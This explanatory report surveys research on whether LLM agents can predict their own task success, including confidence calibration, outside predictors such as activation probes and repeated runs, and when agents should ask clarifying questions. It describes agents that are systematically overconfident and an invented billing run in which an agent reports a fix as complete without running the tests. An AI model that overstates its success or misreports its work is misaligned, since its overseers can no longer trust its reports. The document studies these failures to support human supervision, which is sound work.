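Gemini completed 22% of the tasks, but its estimates of success averaged 99% before the work and 77% in the standard review. An agent that claims certainty of success on every task gets a Brier score equal to its failure rate, which would be 0.78 here. Gemini's estimates before the work scored 0.77, which is hardly better. Patches it rated close to 100% were right only about 20% of the time, so a supervisor using the 0.95 threshold would accept about four bad patches for every good one and would think the reviews unnecessary.

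For all three models, a supervisor would have made better predictions by ignoring the agent's estimates and always guessing the model's overall success rate. That constant guess has a Brier score of 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude, and every row of the table has a higher (worse) score. The comparison is a little unfair because nobody had told the agents that they would fail most of the tasks. A supervisor with no record of earlier runs wouldn't know that either, but one with a record should start from the past success rate and adjust it for the agent's estimate only as far as past results justify.

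The errors also skewed toward overconfidence. Across all the models and methods, 62% of the estimates on failed tasks were 0.7 or higher, while 11% of those on successful tasks were below 0.3.

The early estimates had a slightly higher AUROC than the standard reviews, but the difference could be chance. Claude's 95% intervals (0.49 to 0.78 before the work, 0.42 to 0.67 afterwards) overlap heavily, as do GPT's. All three comparisons favoured the early estimate, but if timing made no difference, that would still happen one time in eight with independent comparisons, and these were not fully independent because the models worked on the same tasks. Still, reading the patch did not clearly help, which is surprising.

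Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible patch distracts the reviewing agent from how hard the task is. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. The early agent estimated a 45% chance of success because the fix depended on an exact internal name in the Chromium browser engine, which it could not look up. The reviewing agent saw a sensible-looking patch and estimated 82%, but the patch failed. The bug search should counteract this distraction, and its results offer some support for the explanation. Claude's AUROC returned to 0.64 and Gemini's rose to 0.57, but GPT's stayed low at 0.55.

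Agents became less confident as they worked. Between 25% and 75% of the way through, the mean estimate of success fell from 0.67 to 0.47 for GPT, from 0.87 to 0.67 for Gemini and from 0.58 to 0.17 for Claude. This brought GPT and Gemini closer to their real success rates but left Claude's estimate 10 percentage points too low. The drop was little help in identifying failing runs, because confidence also fell on successful ones. The average estimates for the two groups stayed within 0.05 of each other. Claude's confidence fell slightly more on successes (by 0.46) than on failures (by 0.38), so a supervisor who stopped the runs with the largest drops would have stopped successful runs a little more often than failing ones.

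Gemini may be an exception to the general finding that doubt during the work was uninformative. Its AUROC rose from 0.49 at the first checkpoint to 0.64 at the second and third, which equals the best figure in the table, although the estimate is imprecise because there were only 22 successes.

Searching for bugs gave the lowest ECE for every model, but cost more than twice as much as a standard review ($0.52 a patch against $0.23). In a repair to the OpenLibrary catalogue, the standard reviewer gave a one-line addition that looked right an 85% chance of success. The agent searching for bugs gave it 25%, because it found that later code would still leave the new field out of the response, and the patch did fail. GPT's improvement came from lowering all its estimates by about the same amount, not from finding faults like this one. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 percentage points on bad patches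 and 5 on good ones, and Claude's by 16 and 8, so the search probably found real faults for these two models. The difference between bad and good patches was not statistically significant for either model, though (p = 0.18 for Gemini and p = 0.09 for Claude).

Agreement between models is weak evidence that their prediction is correct. Before the work, all three models made the same prediction, success or failure, on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. With the bug search, they agreed on 44% of the tasks and were correct on 38% of those. In a smaller test on 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini were both overconfident about each other's patches as well as their own, so favouritism towards a model's own work does not explain the overconfidence. GPT rated its own patches higher on average (0.74, against 0.51 for Gemini's), but Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher (0.91,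 against 0.72 for its own).

### Asking the agent that does the work

An outside reader of the code might miss information that the working agent has. In December 2025, Barkan and colleagues asked models to predict their own success, either before they started a task or while they were doing it. They tested Llama, GPT and Claude models, the newest of which, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, dated from late 2025.

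Barkan and colleagues first tested models on 1,140 short Python problems from the BigCodeBench benchmark. They asked each model to predict whether it could solve a problem, without solving it, and to answer only with a percentage. The prompt warned that a later failure would be a very costly mistake. They turned off hidden reasoning in the models that have it, so that those models couldn't work out the whole solution before predicting. Every model overestimated its success rate despite the warning, but most were better than chance at ranking the problems by how likely they were to solve them.

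More capable models were not generally better at predicting their own success. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as general ability rose, and ranking seemed to improve too. Most of them still ranked problems less well than several Llama and GPT models, though. The Llama and GPT families showed no trend in overconfidence or ranking. These results are from tests with reasoning turned off. A company would normally leave it on, so the results may not describe the same models in ordinary use.

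A further experiment avoided that limitation by using tasks too long to solve in one stretch of reasoning. Ten model configurations, five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic, worked on 499 repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an older and generally easier set than SWE-bench Pro. Each agent could make up to 70 tool calls. After every call, and once more after submitting its work, it estimated its chance of success. Barkan and colleagues told the agents that accurate estimates mattered more than solving the task. If an agent finished early, they carried its last estimate forward to the remaining steps, so that the scores for late steps would also include the shorter runs.

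Contrary to the researchers' expectation, most of the models' estimates did not improve as the agents became familiar with the code. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. Four of the ten configurations ranked their tasks significantly better after finishing than after the first tool call: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 with reasoning off. Reasoning models did no better than the others, and some did worse.

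The Sonnet models' AUROC rose in the early steps and then fell below its starting value. At first, their confidence rose faster on tasks they would complete than on tasks they would fail, which separated the two groups. But confidence on the failed tasks kept rising, and the gap closed. A supervisor who can ask these models only once during a run should ask early. For several of them, AUROC recovered when they reflected on the submitted answer, so asking after submission was also more useful than asking shortly before it.

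In the contract experiment, the models' choices closely followed the estimates they stated, although an agent's decisions could in principle depend on something else. Barkan and colleagues had no human results for these coding tasks. They cite a study of trivia and hand-drawn pictures in which language models judged their own accuracy about as well as people did, or better, so poor self-prediction may not be unique to machines.

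### Fifteen models over two years

Neither experiment covers a model from 2026, but Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) to Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026). They asked each agent how confident it was only after it had finished the task. They used the 26 cleaned airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. A GAIA question may require the agent to browse the web, read files and run code, and the answer must match a short reference answer.

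Calibration improved noticeably in the recent models, and Claude models did best on both benchmarks. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) was notably well calibrated. Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) was the only model that consistently underestimated its chance of success, so overconfidence is not inevitable. Reusing an old correction is also risky, because one that lowers an overconfident model's estimates would make Opus 4.7's less accurate.

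Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models did worse than older ones. Even so, the curves that Rabanser and colleagues plot suggest that agents still know their limits better in GAIA's research tasks than in τ-bench's customer service tasks. When the researchers kept only the most confident τ-bench results, most models did no better than if results had been kept at random. Only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7 gained, and their gains were modest. On GAIA, most models gained something, and Gemini 2.5 Flash (April 2025), GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and Opus 4.5 did particularly well. Discrimination on τ-bench seems to have risen from almost nothing to a little, while on GAIA it started higher and stayed there.

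The τ-bench calibration plots show that all the agents were severely overconfident, and only the newer Claude models improved, modestly. With most of these models, an airline that sent its agent's least confident conversations to a supervisor would have caught about as many failures by picking conversations at random.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the later stages of training have become better at reducing overconfidence on average. They attribute the progress in discrimination on τ-bench to its limited range of actions and to the simulated customer, whose replies may show the agent whether it has solved the problem, which a web search doesn't do. These explanations are plausible but untested, and 26 tasks with a single agent design are a narrow basis for a claim about customer service.

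### Why the results differ

| Study | Tasks | Who estimates, and when | Newest models | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barkan and colleagues | BigCodeBench; SWE-bench Verified | The working model, before or after each tool call | Late 2025 | Overconfident throughout; rising confidence in the Sonnet models |
| Kaddour and colleagues | SWE-bench Pro | A separate agent, before, during and after | Late 2025 | Very overconfident; falling confidence during the work |
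| Rabanser and colleagues | τ-bench; GAIA | The working agent, after only | May 2026 | Better calibration; mixed discrimination |

The two coding studies found that confidence moved in opposite directions during the work, perhaps partly because of who gave the estimate. An agent in the middle of a repair has just chosen its next step and presumably thinks it is a good one. Kaddour and colleagues instead gave a separate agent the partial record and told it to look for signs of confusion, and an unfinished repair can look like a failing one to an outsider. The tasks and models also differed, so the comparison cannot show whether the source of the estimate explains the difference. Testing that would require asking the working agent and an outside reader the same question about the same runs.

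In both studies, Claude models distinguished successes from failures better early in a run than late. Opus 4.5's AUROC in the SWE-bench Pro test was 0.64 before the work began, 0.62 a quarter of the way through, and 0.52 at both later checkpoints, which resembles the rise and fall that Barkan and colleagues found in the Sonnet models. The results for OpenAI's models differed between the studies. Most of them improved during the work on SWE-bench Verified, while GPT-5.2-Codex stayed near chance on SWE-bench Pro.

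Base rates probably explain much of the difference in calibration. An agent that reports 0.9 confidence on every task has an ECE of 0.40 if it completes half of them and 0.05 if it completes 85%, although its estimates are no more informative in the second case. Accuracy rose steadily across the models that Rabanser and colleagues tested, so calibration could have improved partly because agents succeeded more often while reporting the same confidence. This would also explain why discrimination on GAIA did not improve, since a constant estimate of 0.9 gives an AUROC of 0.5 at any success rate. Base rates cannot be the whole explanation, because an agent that always gives high estimates is underconfident only if it succeeds nearly every time. The underconfidence of Opus 4.7 therefore probably reflects a change in the estimates it reported.

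AUROC also depends on the tasks. Successes are easier to tell from failures when a set mixes trivial and very hard questions than when all are equally difficult, and GAIA has three levels of difficulty. As agents improve, they stop failing in obvious ways, and the remaining failures may be harder for them to notice. AUROC could then stagnate even if an agent had become better at judging any particular task.

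The prompts also differed. Barkan and colleagues warned about costly mistakes in one experiment and stressed accurate estimates in another, while Rabanser and colleagues listed things to consider. No version removed overconfidence in the coding tests, but the gap between the standard review and the bug search shows that wording alone can move a model's average by more than ten points. Two models can therefore be compared safely only when both were asked the same question. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a September 2026 survey and experiment, also describes the evidence on language models' calibration as mixed.

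### Newer models and longer tasks

None of these three studies includes a model released after May 2026. Developers' own reports sometimes discuss calibration, but not always in the sense these studies use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's system card (the report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November. Expert teams had used the model for scientific planning in an exercise, and the card describes it as "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" and says it overrated minor variations on existing work. This assessment concerns the model's judgment of ideas and provides no success rate to compare with a stated probability, but it gives supervisors of research work reason to be wary when the model is enthusiastic about an idea.

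Success rates have since risen considerably. The agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested completed between 22% and 35% of the tasks in their sample. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Claude Fable 5's Benchmarks Are Self-Reported, Epoch AI's Evaluation Is Pending*. The set-ups are not identical, but an agent with that success rate that still gave Gemini 3 Pro's average estimate of 77% would look well calibrated on this benchmark, even if it were no better at predicting which tasks it would complete.

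The same habit would also be badly wrong on longer work. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) tested nine recent models on coding tasks in which an agent must keep building on its own earlier code, and counted a run as solved only if every step earned full credit. Claude Fable 5.1 solved 17.8% of its runs and Gemini 4 Argon 10.1%. An average estimate of 77% would be about 59 points too high for Fable 5.1. Across all nine models, the solve rate was 15.0% for optimisation tasks and 2.9% for version upgrades, so knowing just the type of task helps a supervisor judge the odds of success.

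Each model attempted every task four times, so the results show how much an estimate based on the task alone could achieve. Gemini 4 Argon solved 27.5% of the tasks at least once, but only about 37% of its attempts at those tasks succeeded. Fable 5.1 solved 24.6% at least once, and about 72% of its attempts at those tasks succeeded. If each model could identify exactly which tasks it sometimes solves and declined the rest, most of Fable 5.1's remaining attempts would succeed, but most of Argon's would still fail. Argon's supervisor would also need a way to tell its successful attempts from its failed ones.

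## Estimating an agent's chance of success from other signals

A supervisor who cannot rely on an agent's stated confidence can estimate its chance of success from other evidence. Some of this evidence comes from inside the model, such as the probabilities it assigned to the words it wrote. The rest comes from the agent's behaviour, including how the run unfolded and what the agent does when it attempts the same task again. The methods require very different levels of access, and some that look accurate do little more than guess the agent's average success rate.

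### A short run for comparing the methods

Suppose invoice previews in the billing software leave the last line out of the total, and the company asks an agent to fix this. The run has six steps:

1. The agent opens the function that adds up invoice lines and finds a loop that stops one line early.
2. It corrects the loop.
3. It runs the function on a three-line invoice and gets the right total.
4. It tries to run the project's tests, but a required package fails to install.
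5. It tries another version of the package, which also fails.
6. It reports that the fault is fixed.

The previews are now right, but the code that prints the final bills was already adding the missing line, so customers will pay for it twice. The tests would have caught this. The rest of this section uses invented figures for this run.

### Token probabilities

A language model writes text in tokens, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token before choosing one. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole text. If the correction in step 2 consists of four tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.6, the product is 0.41. Longer texts have lower products almost regardless of their quality, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead, which they call the length-normalised sequence probability:

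LNSP = (p₁ · p₂ · … · p_L)^(1/L)

Here L is the number of tokens, and the result for step 2 is 0.80. Forty tokens with the same geometric mean would have a product of about 0.0001. King and colleagues found the plain products nearly useless on real agent tasks because almost all of them were close to zero.

The evaluator then has to combine the steps' values into one score. Suppose the six steps have values of 0.95, 0.80, 0.92, 0.90, 0.61 and 0.97. The mean is 0.86, the minimum is 0.61 and the last value is 0.97, so whether this run looks safe depends on which rule the evaluator uses. Neither of the last two values is related to the double charge. Step 5 is low because the agent could reasonably have tried several versions of the package, and step 6 is high because reports of success are formulaic.

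The choice of rule matters just as much in real runs. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) tested five models on 478 tool-use tasks, most of them simulated customer service. For one model on telecom tasks, the mean of the step probabilities had an AUROC of 0.73, but another rule applied to the same probabilities had an AUROC of 0.23, far below the 0.5 expected by chance. Of the 240 combinations of model, task set and scoring rule, 91 were below 0.5. A company would therefore need its own labelled runs to choose a rule, even though the method involves no training.

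Token probabilities take almost no extra work to obtain if the model's interface supplies them, but many commercial interfaces do not. The usual workaround is to have an open model process the same text and use its probabilities. King and colleagues did this with Qwen-3.8 27B, using the length-normalised probability of the agent's final action as the estimate. On coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the ECE was only 0.10, but the AUROC was 0.47, slightly below the chance level of 0.5. The method looked well calibrated because most estimates were close to their mean of 0.69, and this typical token probability happened to be near the agents' success rate of 73%.

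### Agreement between repeated runs

An agent that reaches the same result every time is more likely to be right than one whose results vary. To measure this, an evaluator runs the task again several times with random sampling turned on and compares the new runs with the original. One comparison looks only at which kinds of action each run contains:

Agreement = (1/m) Σⱼ |S ∩ Sⱼ| / |S ∪ Sⱼ|

Here m is the number of extra runs, S is the set of action types in the original run and Sⱼ is the set in extra run j. The billing run contains five types: opening a file, editing, running code, installing a package and reporting. Suppose one repeat has the same five, another skips the installation, and a third also skips it but searches the code for other uses of the function. The overlaps are 1, 4/5 and 4/6, for an average agreement of 0.82. A language model can also judge whether each repeat reached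 the same outcome as the original. In the third repeat, the agent's search would find the code that prints the bills and the agent would correct both places, so only two of the three outcomes match and the agreement is 0.67.

That is fairly high for a failed repair, and it would be 1 if the third repeat had also missed the problem. Agreement cannot reveal a mistake that the agent makes every time. Bouchard and Chauhan found an extreme case in a model that completed only 11% of its telecom tasks. Most comparisons were between two failed attempts, and judged agreement had an AUROC of 0.34.

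The method did better elsewhere. With three extra runs, agreement between actions had a mean AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.69 when the model assessed its own finished run and 0.63 for token probabilities. These averages use the best variant of each method for each model and task set, which favours methods with more variants. Bouchard and Chauhan tried four ways of comparing actions but only two forms of self-assessment, so the lead of 0.01 to 0.02 over self-assessment does not justify three more runs.

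Cost is the main obstacle. The judge adds only about $0.002 per task, but each repeat run costs as much as the original, and Mao's *Thesis Proposal* (2026) gives 5 to 10 as the typical number of samples. The company also needs a copy of its environment that it can reset, because otherwise four runs of a refund task could issue the same refund four times. Repeating only the next action from a fixed record is cheaper, but it gave an AUROC of at most 0.59 in Bouchard and Chauhan's test on airline tasks.

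### A classifier trained on features of the run

Instead of choosing one rule for combining token probabilities, an evaluator can compute many summaries of a run and let past outcomes determine their weights. In January 2026, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, did this with 48 features. Nineteen describe how the probabilities change over the run, 14 describe the first and last steps, 10 describe how stable the probabilities are, and five describe the number of steps and tokens. A logistic regression turns them into an estimate:

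c = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

The vector x holds the features, and the evaluator fits the weights w and the constant b to runs with known outcomes. One version of the method drops features that contribute little.

For the billing run, the features would include the six steps, the fall from 0.90 to 0.61 at step 5 and the high final value. If similar falls were common in earlier failed runs, the classifier's estimate would be low. That estimate would be correct for this run, but for a poor reason, because a sound repair with the same installation trouble would also get a low estimate.

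Zhang and colleagues tested the method on eight benchmarks, using up to 500 tasks from each. A language model graded the answers and agreed with human experts on 90% to 95% of a sample. The table gives ECE and then AUROC for three of the benchmarks.

| Method | SimpleQA (factual questions) | GPQA (graduate science) | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.121, 0.655 | 0.454, 0.593 | 0.656, 0.614 |
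| Last-step token probability, rescaled | 0.071, 0.698 | 0.139, 0.610 | 0.436, 0.628 |
| Run features, reduced set | 0.068, 0.752 | 0.102, 0.706 | 0.031, 0.644 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, the fall in ECE is large but the gain in AUROC is small. The rescaled baseline was also at a disadvantage there, because Zhang and colleagues used temperature scaling, which in its standard form divides the log-odds of an estimate by a constant. This can pull an estimate of 0.9 towards 0.5 but never below it, so it cannot correct overconfident estimates for an agent that fails most of the time. Platt scaling can, because it also adds a constant. The results on SimpleQA and GPQA are better evidence for the features, since AUROC rose by 0.05 and 0.10 over the rescaled baseline.

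Run length may account for much of what such classifiers learn. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) cites an analysis in which failed coding runs were consistently longer than successful ones. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* found that agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. When Zhang and colleagues pooled 3,446 runs from seven benchmarks, a classifier using only the five length features had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.84 using all 48 features. The 0.84 is higher than the AUROC on any single benchmark, probably because the classifier could tell easy benchmarks from hard ones.

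*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) describes a fairer test that never splits a task's runs between training and testing. It also computes AUROC within tasks and compares each predictor with a baseline that uses only the token position, its logarithm and the number of turns.

Zhang and colleagues' method takes less than 10 milliseconds for a run of 2,000 tokens, so the main requirement is labelled runs. On SimpleQA, 100 to 400 labelled runs were enough for it to beat neural networks trained on the same data. A classifier trained on SimpleQA worked about as well on HotpotQA, another set of factual questions, as one trained on HotpotQA. It did worse on GPQA, which is less similar to SimpleQA. Its expected calibration error (ECE) there was 0.304, compared with 0.102 for a classifier trained on GPQA.

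Applying a classifier to a new benchmark did not always worsen both calibration and ranking. A classifier trained on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, had almost the same AUROC on Humanity's Last Exam as one trained on that exam (0.645 against 0.644), but a much higher ECE (0.504 against 0.031). In such a case, a company could keep the old classifier and correct its estimates with a few new labels. Zhang and colleagues also trained one classifier on seven benchmarks and applied it to GAIA, the set of assistant tasks. It was better calibrated than a classifier trained on GAIA's 165 tasks (an ECE of 0.118 against 0.142) but worse at ranking (an AUROC of 0.647 against 0.686).

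### A classifier trained on internal activations

While a model processes a token, it represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called activations, which each layer of the network updates. Activations may contain information about success that does not affect the model's words or their probabilities. In September 2026, *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* compared two ways of using them.

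The action probe records the final layer's activations at the end of each action and averages them over the run. It leaves out the command that submits the work, so that the classifier cannot simply learn how runs end. It then compresses the average into 64 numbers, and a logistic regression turns these into a probability. The other method measures how far the activations move from one point in the run to the next:

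d = 1 − (h_t · h_{t+1}) / (‖h_t‖ ‖h_{t+1}‖)

Here h_t and h_{t+1} are the activations at two successive points, and d is 0 if they point in the same direction. A classifier receives 28 summaries of such movements.

In the billing run, the action probe would average the activations from steps 1 to 5. The movement method would include how much the activations changed when the installation error came back. Nobody could find the double charge by inspecting these numbers. The classifier's output can only show that the run resembles earlier successes or failures.

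The researchers tested three small open coding models on 200 shell tasks, 1,014 database queries and 971 Python problems, with at most ten turns each. They trained and tested every method on the same divisions of the data, with Zhang and colleagues' 48 features as one baseline. The AUROCs for the largest model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, were:

| Method | Shell | Database | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token probability | 0.627 | 0.624 | 0.555 |
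| 48 run features | 0.743 | 0.743 | 0.655 |
| Movement of activations | 0.761 | 0.771 | 0.646 |
| Action probe | 0.814 | 0.842 | 0.711 |

The action probe had the highest AUROC in eight of the nine combinations of model and task type, and the movement method did in the ninth. Token probabilities often had the lowest ECE despite being nearly uninformative. For DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on Python, their ECE was 0.002 and their AUROC was 0.52.

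The action probe ranked runs well, but its scores may largely reflect task difficulty. Each model attempted each task once, so the researchers could not compare good and bad attempts at the same task. Bulut's predictor, which also used a model's internal state, did well across different mathematics problems but no better than chance when comparing attempts at the same problem. The action probe might likewise detect that a database query is hard without detecting that a particular attempt at it went wrong.

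The method requires access to the model's internals, so only the developers of most commercial models could use it on them. The calculation takes less than 0.05 milliseconds per action, but standard software for running models discards activations, so the researchers had to process every finished run a second time to recover them. A company could modify the software to keep the activations and compute an estimate before each action takes effect. The published scores do not show how well that would work, because they use averages over complete runs.

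### Splitting success into smaller claims

A reviewer asked for one overall judgment may be impressed by a plausible repair and overlook that nobody ran the tests. Safety engineers guard against this with assurance cases, which break a claim such as "this system is safe" into smaller claims and attach evidence to each. In October 2026, King and colleagues adapted the idea to agents in four steps:

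1. A language model splits the claim that the agent completed its task into smaller claims that are each necessary and together sufficient. It continues until each one can be checked directly.
2. The model attaches evidence from the run to each of the final claims, citing step numbers, and labels it as supporting, undermining or unverified.
3. In a separate call for each final claim, a model estimates the probability that the claim is true.
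4. The method multiplies these probabilities.

For the billing run, the final claims might be that the loop counts every line exactly once, that totals are right for very short invoices, and that the rest of the billing software still works. The first claim gets 0.95 because step 3 of the run supports it. The second gets 0.90 because the corrected loop looks general. The third gets 0.55 because the failed installations left it unverified. The product is 0.47, which is low enough for a review, and the reviewer can see from the individual scores that the third claim most needs checking, which the other methods don't show.

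Multiplying is correct only if the claims are independent given the record. Without that assumption, the individual probabilities still set limits:

max(0, Σ pᵢ − (m − 1)) ≤ P(all true) ≤ min pᵢ

Here m is the number of claims. The chance that all three are true cannot exceed 0.55, the chance that the least likely one is true. The chance that at least one is false cannot exceed 0.60, the sum of their individual chances of being false (0.05, 0.10 and 0.45), so the chance that all three are true is at least 0.40. If the three estimates are right, the independence assumption makes little difference here, but with a dozen claims the two limits can be very far apart.

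King and colleagues scored 2,094 runs in which GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3 worked on software repairs (SWE-bench Verified), business workflows (EnterpriseOps-Gym) and long tasks with supplied instructions (SkillsBench). The table gives ECE, Brier score and AUROC, in that order, with Qwen-3.8 27B as the reviewing model. The last row is calculated from the agents' success rates.

| Method | Software repairs | Business workflows | Long tasks |
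|---|---|---|---|
| One overall estimate | 0.18, 0.22, 0.66 | 0.49, 0.47, 0.60 | 0.41, 0.41, 0.65 |
| Second model's token probabilities | 0.10, 0.21, 0.47 | 0.22, 0.28, 0.61 | 0.16, 0.28, 0.46 |
| Smaller claims | 0.09, 0.20, 0.57 | 0.13, 0.24, 0.62 | 0.11, 0.24, 0.65 |
| Constant estimate equal to the success rate | 0, 0.20, 0.50 | 0, 0.24, 0.50 | 0, 0.25, 0.50 |

The smaller-claims method had the lowest ECE of the three real methods on every benchmark, although its advantage over the second model's token probabilities on software repairs and long tasks could be due to chance. But its Brier scores were about the same as the constant estimate's. King and colleagues also measured how well each method supports decisions to accept or reject results, averaged over different levels of risk. The smaller-claims method scored 0.37, 0.08 and 0.14 on the three benchmarks, and by the same formula the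 constant estimate would score about 0.38, 0.09 and 0.15. The method is therefore most valuable to a company with no record of past success rates. A company with such a record gains mainly the explanation and a modest ability to rank results.

The improvement in calibration seems to come mostly from multiplying the scores for individual claims. On a separate set of 495 runs, the ECE was 0.35 when the reviewing model saw the finished list of claims and evidence but gave one overall estimate, and 0.10 when it scored each claim separately and the scores were multiplied. Each additional claim lowers the product, which helps when estimates are too high but can make them too low. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the reviewer, the average estimate for business workflows was 0.15, although the agents completed 39% of them.

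The method can also give a wrong score when evidence is missing. In one business workflow, the agent entered an invalid status, received an error and corrected it. The evidence list included the error but not the correction, so one claim scored 0.10 and the whole run scored only 0.08, even though it succeeded. A person could find and overrule this mistake by checking the cited step. An estimate costs $0.04 to $0.07, while the runs cost between $0.15 and $1.06 on average.

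### Is self-assessment still necessary?

A classifier can rank database queries with an AUROC of 0.84 without using agents' own estimates. A company with the necessary access and a few hundred labelled runs of similar work has little need for those estimates when deciding which finished results to review. To check whether they help, it can fit one predictor with the agent's estimate and one without it, and drop the estimate if it does not improve the Brier score on new tasks.

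Many companies will not have those labels, or will change models before they have collected enough. Repeated runs and smaller claims need no labels, but neither clearly ranks results better than simply asking for an estimate. Agreement between actions beat self-assessment by only 0.01 to 0.02 in Bouchard and Chauhan's averages, and smaller claims did worse than one overall estimate on software repairs. Poor transfer matters less when only the calibration fails, because a few new labels can correct it. On GPQA, however, the transferred classifier's ranking also got worse.

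An outside predictor does not make the agent stop, but the harness can halt a run whenever the estimate falls below a limit. But halting the run does not resolve the problem that caused the low estimate. If the company has two contradictory rounding rules, the supervisor can learn from an agent's question that there is a choice to make, but not from an estimate of 0.3. The supervisor also cannot tell from the estimate whether the task is infeasible or a stronger agent could complete it.

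These predictors are also unproven during a run, since Bouchard and Chauhan, Zhang and colleagues, King and colleagues and the researchers who used activations all scored finished runs. Zhang and colleagues proposed an early-warning version of their classifier but did not test it. In the billing run, the agent had the most useful information at step 4, when it could have reported that the tests would not run. Outside predictors can replace an agent's stated probability in some settings, but they are a poor substitute for its questions and refusals.

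### Choosing a method

Access to the model is usually the first limit on which methods a company can use. A company using a closed commercial model can often use only the methods based on repeated runs or smaller claims, while one that runs an open model itself can use any of the five.

| Method | Access and data needed | Extra cost | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Probabilities from the agent's model or a second model; some labelled runs to choose a rule | Almost none with direct access | After a run, once tested on similar tasks |
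| Repeated runs | An environment that can be reset | Three or more full runs per task | Before accepting a costly or irreversible result |
| Run features | Token probabilities; roughly 100 to 500 labelled runs | Milliseconds per run, plus labelling | After a run, for large volumes of similar work |
| Internal activations | The model's internals; the study used 200 to about 1,000 labelled runs per task type | Under 0.05 milliseconds per action, plus labelling and modified software | After a run; possible before each action, but untested |
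| Smaller claims | The text of the run | $0.04 to $0.07 per run | After a run, when there are no labels or a reviewer needs reasons |

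## Testing whether an agent asks at the right moment

An agent that asks a good question can prevent a failure that a confidence estimate would only predict, but a person has to stop to answer. An evaluator therefore needs to know which problems the agent raises, which it guesses at without saying so, and how often it interrupts unnecessarily.

### What makes a flag useful

Suppose one of the billing software's two contradictory rules rounds each invoice line and the other rounds only the total. The supervisor can answer in a minute if the agent asks which rule to follow, but has to find the contradiction unaided if the agent asks whether there is anything else it should know. *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark that removes or blurs details in short programming problems, penalises redundant questions on the grounds that one precise question helps a user more than ten vague ones.

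The agent should also ask only about things it cannot find out itself. If a settings file gives the currency, the agent should read the file instead of asking the user. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) includes this rule in the prompt for the model that writes the questions. That model may ask one concise question about what the user wants, but not about anything the agent's tools could retrieve. In *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026), the agent chooses between asking the user, checking a fact with a tool, and going ahead. The choice depends on how much of its uncertainty comes from an ambiguous goal and how much would remain if the user clarified that goal.

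A single confidence estimate doesn't show this difference. Suppose the agent thinks the two rounding rules are equally likely to be right, and would implement either correctly 95% of the time. Its chance of success is 0.5 × 0.95, or about 0.48. It might have the same chance on a clearly described fault that is hard to fix. Asking about the rounding rule raises the chance to 0.95, but no answer from the supervisor makes the hard fault easier. With the earlier figures ($500 gained from a good repair, $1,000 lost from a bad one that goes live, $20 spent on the run), an unreviewed run on the rounding task would lose about $300 on average without the answer and earn about $400 with it.

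*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* therefore has the agent report two numbers at every step, its uncertainty about the request and its confidence in its own action. A request uncertainty of 0.5 means the user probably has an unstated preference about at least one choice the goal leaves open. The rounding task would score high on both numbers, and the hard fault low on both.

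### How long an answer stays useful

A flag also has to arrive before the agent has built too much on a guess. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how quickly an answer loses its value. They took 84 task descriptions from which other researchers had already removed information, and supplied the missing part 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through a run, whether or not the agent had noticed the gap. They expected the value of an answer to follow

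V(t) ≤ V(0) · (1 − C(t))

where V(t) is the improvement in the success rate from an answer at time t, and C(t) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depend on the missing information. If half of them do, an answer can bring at most half of its original benefit, provided the agent cannot undo what it has done.

The table gives the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts. A missing goal means the agent isn't told exactly what to deliver, and a missing input means it isn't told which data to use. MCP-Atlas consists of short tasks that require the right tools, and SWE-bench Pro is the set of difficult software repairs.

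| Missing information | Never supplied | At 10% | At 50% | At 90% | Supplied from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Goal, SWE-bench Pro | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Input, SWE-bench Pro | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal 10% of the way through a run was almost as good as knowing it from the start, but by halfway most of the benefit had gone. Gulati and colleagues say in their abstract that any answer after the midpoint is worse than none. Their results for software repairs contradict this, since a goal supplied 90% of the way through still raised the success rate from 0.46 to 0.71. An agent can rewrite a patch, whereas MCP-Atlas runs last only 6 to 20 actions and leave little time to change course. Each row covers only 18 to 28 combinations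 of model and task, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance. A late question about rounding is therefore probably still worth asking unless the bills have already gone out.

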